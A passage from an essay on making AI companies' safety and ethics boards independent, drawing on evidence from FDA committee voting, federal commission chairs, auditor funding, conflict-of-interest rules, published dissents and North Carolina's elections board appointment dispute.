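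The study has no comparison group, because every committee switched on the same day. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during these years, which the researchers tried to adjust for. Newer drugs had been on the market for less time, so problems had less time to appear. The evidence that unanimity fell is therefore firmer than the evidence that decisions improved.

Simultaneous voting also leaves the speaking order unchanged. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analyses divided votes on an FDA heart-device panel between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at once. One possible reason is that early speakers persuaded the others. Changing the speaking order between meetings, or asking for short written opinions before the discussion, would at least stop the same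 people from always going first.

Of these design choices, simultaneous voting perhaps has the strongest evidence relative to how hard it is to adopt. An AI company's safety committee could adopt it at its next meeting without anyone giving up power. It does not help against members loyal to management, who would cast the same votes in any order.

### Agenda, staff and money

Members cannot vote independently on questions they never see. Phillips found in *Commission Chairs* that the chair runs the staff and the agenda at most US federal commissions, and that the other members have legal power to restrict what the chair does at fewer than one in five. In December 2021, three Democratic directors of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, voted to publish a request for information over the Republican chair's opposition. Because the staff reported to the chair,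 the agency's top lawyer refused to have it published.

Phillips also cites a study of the Federal Communications Commission in which the chair dissented or wrote separately on only 119 of 9,279 orders. A chair who decides what comes to a vote can usually avoid losing. Phillips proposes choosing chairs without the president's involvement and giving the other members more authority and larger offices of their own. For an AI board, a rule that any two members can put a question on the agenda and ask staff for documents would achieve much of the same effect. The board would lose some time, since two members could use the rule to pursue a pet issue.

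Schuett and colleagues advise a board to build its own contacts among employees, because managers may withhold information or bury the important parts in long documents. They add that whistleblowers' reports can be too negative, just as managers' reports can be too positive, so a board needs several sources.

The best evidence on how payment affects independence comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditors, which Raji and colleagues describe. Auditors reported more accurately when a central pool paid them than when the companies they audited did. The vehicle inspection studies that Raji and colleagues cite found a similar problem: car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones, and inspectors who fail cars lose customers. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accrediting body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

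Unlike an auditor, an ethics board usually serves only one company, so it cannot lose business to a more lenient rival. But the company can still cut its budget. Schuett and colleagues prefer funding that passes through a trust and covers several years in advance, as Meta's funding for its Oversight Board does. Meta's cuts to that board show that this arrangement only postpones the pressure. A fund that several AI developers had to pay into, and that someone else divided, would come closer to the arrangement in the trial.

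Members' pay involves a similar conflict. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, which came to about $15,000 a year for two official meetings. Most experts could afford to give that up in protest. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums, which buys far more of their time but means they lose much more money if they resign. Five of the eight boards in Hadley and colleagues' study relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get volunteers' work on time because their main jobs came first.

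Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the people who know most. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that FDA committee members with financial ties to drug companies were slightly more likely to vote for approval when ties were measured by the FDA's own narrow definition, but less likely under a broader one. The members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than the ties did. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that committees whose members had more valuable ties discussed a wider range of topics, possibly because those members knew the field better.

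This trade-off is severe in AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that build them. Banning the developer's current shareholders and employees seems worth the loss of expertise, but a ban on everyone who ever worked for an AI company would rule out experts such as Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI.

Whoever enforces such ethics rules can keep control of the seat. In March 2026 Bob Rucho resigned from North Carolina's elections board after apparently breaking a state ban on members' political donations. Dave Boliek, the state auditor who had appointed him, asked for the resignation, according to Carolina Journal's *Rucho resigns from State Board of Elections, Hawkins sworn in* (2026). Boliek then filled the seat with someone the Republican Party had previously recommended, so the balance of the board stayed the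 same.

### Signed votes and published dissents

If a board publishes how each member voted, outsiders can check whether members always side with whoever appointed them. Published dissents can also prompt closer oversight. Feinstein and Hemel describe a theory in which minority-party members act as a fire alarm for Congress, which cannot follow everything an agency does but can look closely when somebody dissents. The prospect of a dissent may also push the majority to explain its decision better or to moderate it.

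Feinstein and Hemel note that a board's minority members may not succeed in alerting outsiders to a problem. The majority may keep information from them, they may not want to embarrass their colleagues, or nobody may listen. Dissents on a company's safety committee also lack the audience that an agency's dissents have in Congress and the courts, unless a regulator or an attorney general reads them.

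Publishing members' votes can make them less independent, since judges and arbitrators seem to adjust their dissents to suit whoever controls their next job. Keeping votes secret removes that pressure only if managers cannot learn how members voted, and on a company board they often can.

Members of FDA committees cannot see each other's votes while they are deciding, but afterwards each vote is published with the member's name. A company board whose members fear retaliation could use the same method but delay the names. It could publish the count and both sides' reasons straight away, and the names once the members' terms had ended. Outsiders would know at once that a release had passed by three votes to two, and could eventually check each member's record. On a board of five, though, insiders could often guess who had written a dissent, so delaying the names would protect members from outsiders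 better than from managers.

### Who can rewrite the rules

All these protections depend on who can change them. North Carolina's legislature kept trying to take control of elections boards from the governor. Courts blocked four laws aimed at Governor Cooper, and voters rejected a constitutional amendment on appointments in 2018, according to ABC11's *NC auditor names elections board members after judges let law stand*. The legislature then gave the state auditor, a Republican, the power to appoint the state board, which by then had five members again.

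When Boliek named the members of North Carolina's elections board in May 2025, three of the five kept their seats, according to Carolina Journal's *Judge strikes order saying NC elections board violated own rules* (2026). He replaced one Democrat and one Republican with two Republicans. This changed the party of only one seat, but it turned a 3-2 Democratic majority into a 3-2 Republican one.

In the lawsuit that followed, lawyers for Governor Josh Stein argued that the legislature could move the power again whenever voters elected an auditor it disliked (Carolina Journal, *Appeals Court takes on NC elections board appointments dispute*). The legislature's lawyers replied that the state constitution lets lawmakers assign such duties among elected officials. An appeals court ruled for the legislature in September 2026 (Saksa, 2026, *North Carolina appellate court OKs Republican lawmakers’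 scheme to maintain GOP control*). In October, Stein asked the state's highest court to decide the case (Fowler, 2026, *NC Gov. Hauls Election Board Appointment Fight To Top Court*).

A company's directors can be in the legislature's position if they wrote the oversight board's charter and can amend it. Schuett and colleagues mention an arrangement that would at least make overruling the board harder: the directors could override a decision only with the same voting majority as the board had. Suppose the company has seven directors and an oversight board of five. If the board blocked a release by three votes to two, 60% of the directors would have to agree to override it, which means five of the seven. If the vote were four to one, six directors would have to agree, and if it were unanimous, all seven. Each vote beyond a bare majority would therefore make the decision harder to overturn.

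A board would be more independent if changes to its powers or appointments took effect only after the current members' terms had ended. The company could still correct a bad rule, but it could not change the rules to win a pending vote. Permanent rules would be worse, because boards and their designers make mistakes. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central body to oversee the ethics boards of several AI companies, but this is more complicated, and somebody would have to appoint that body, which would raise the same problems.
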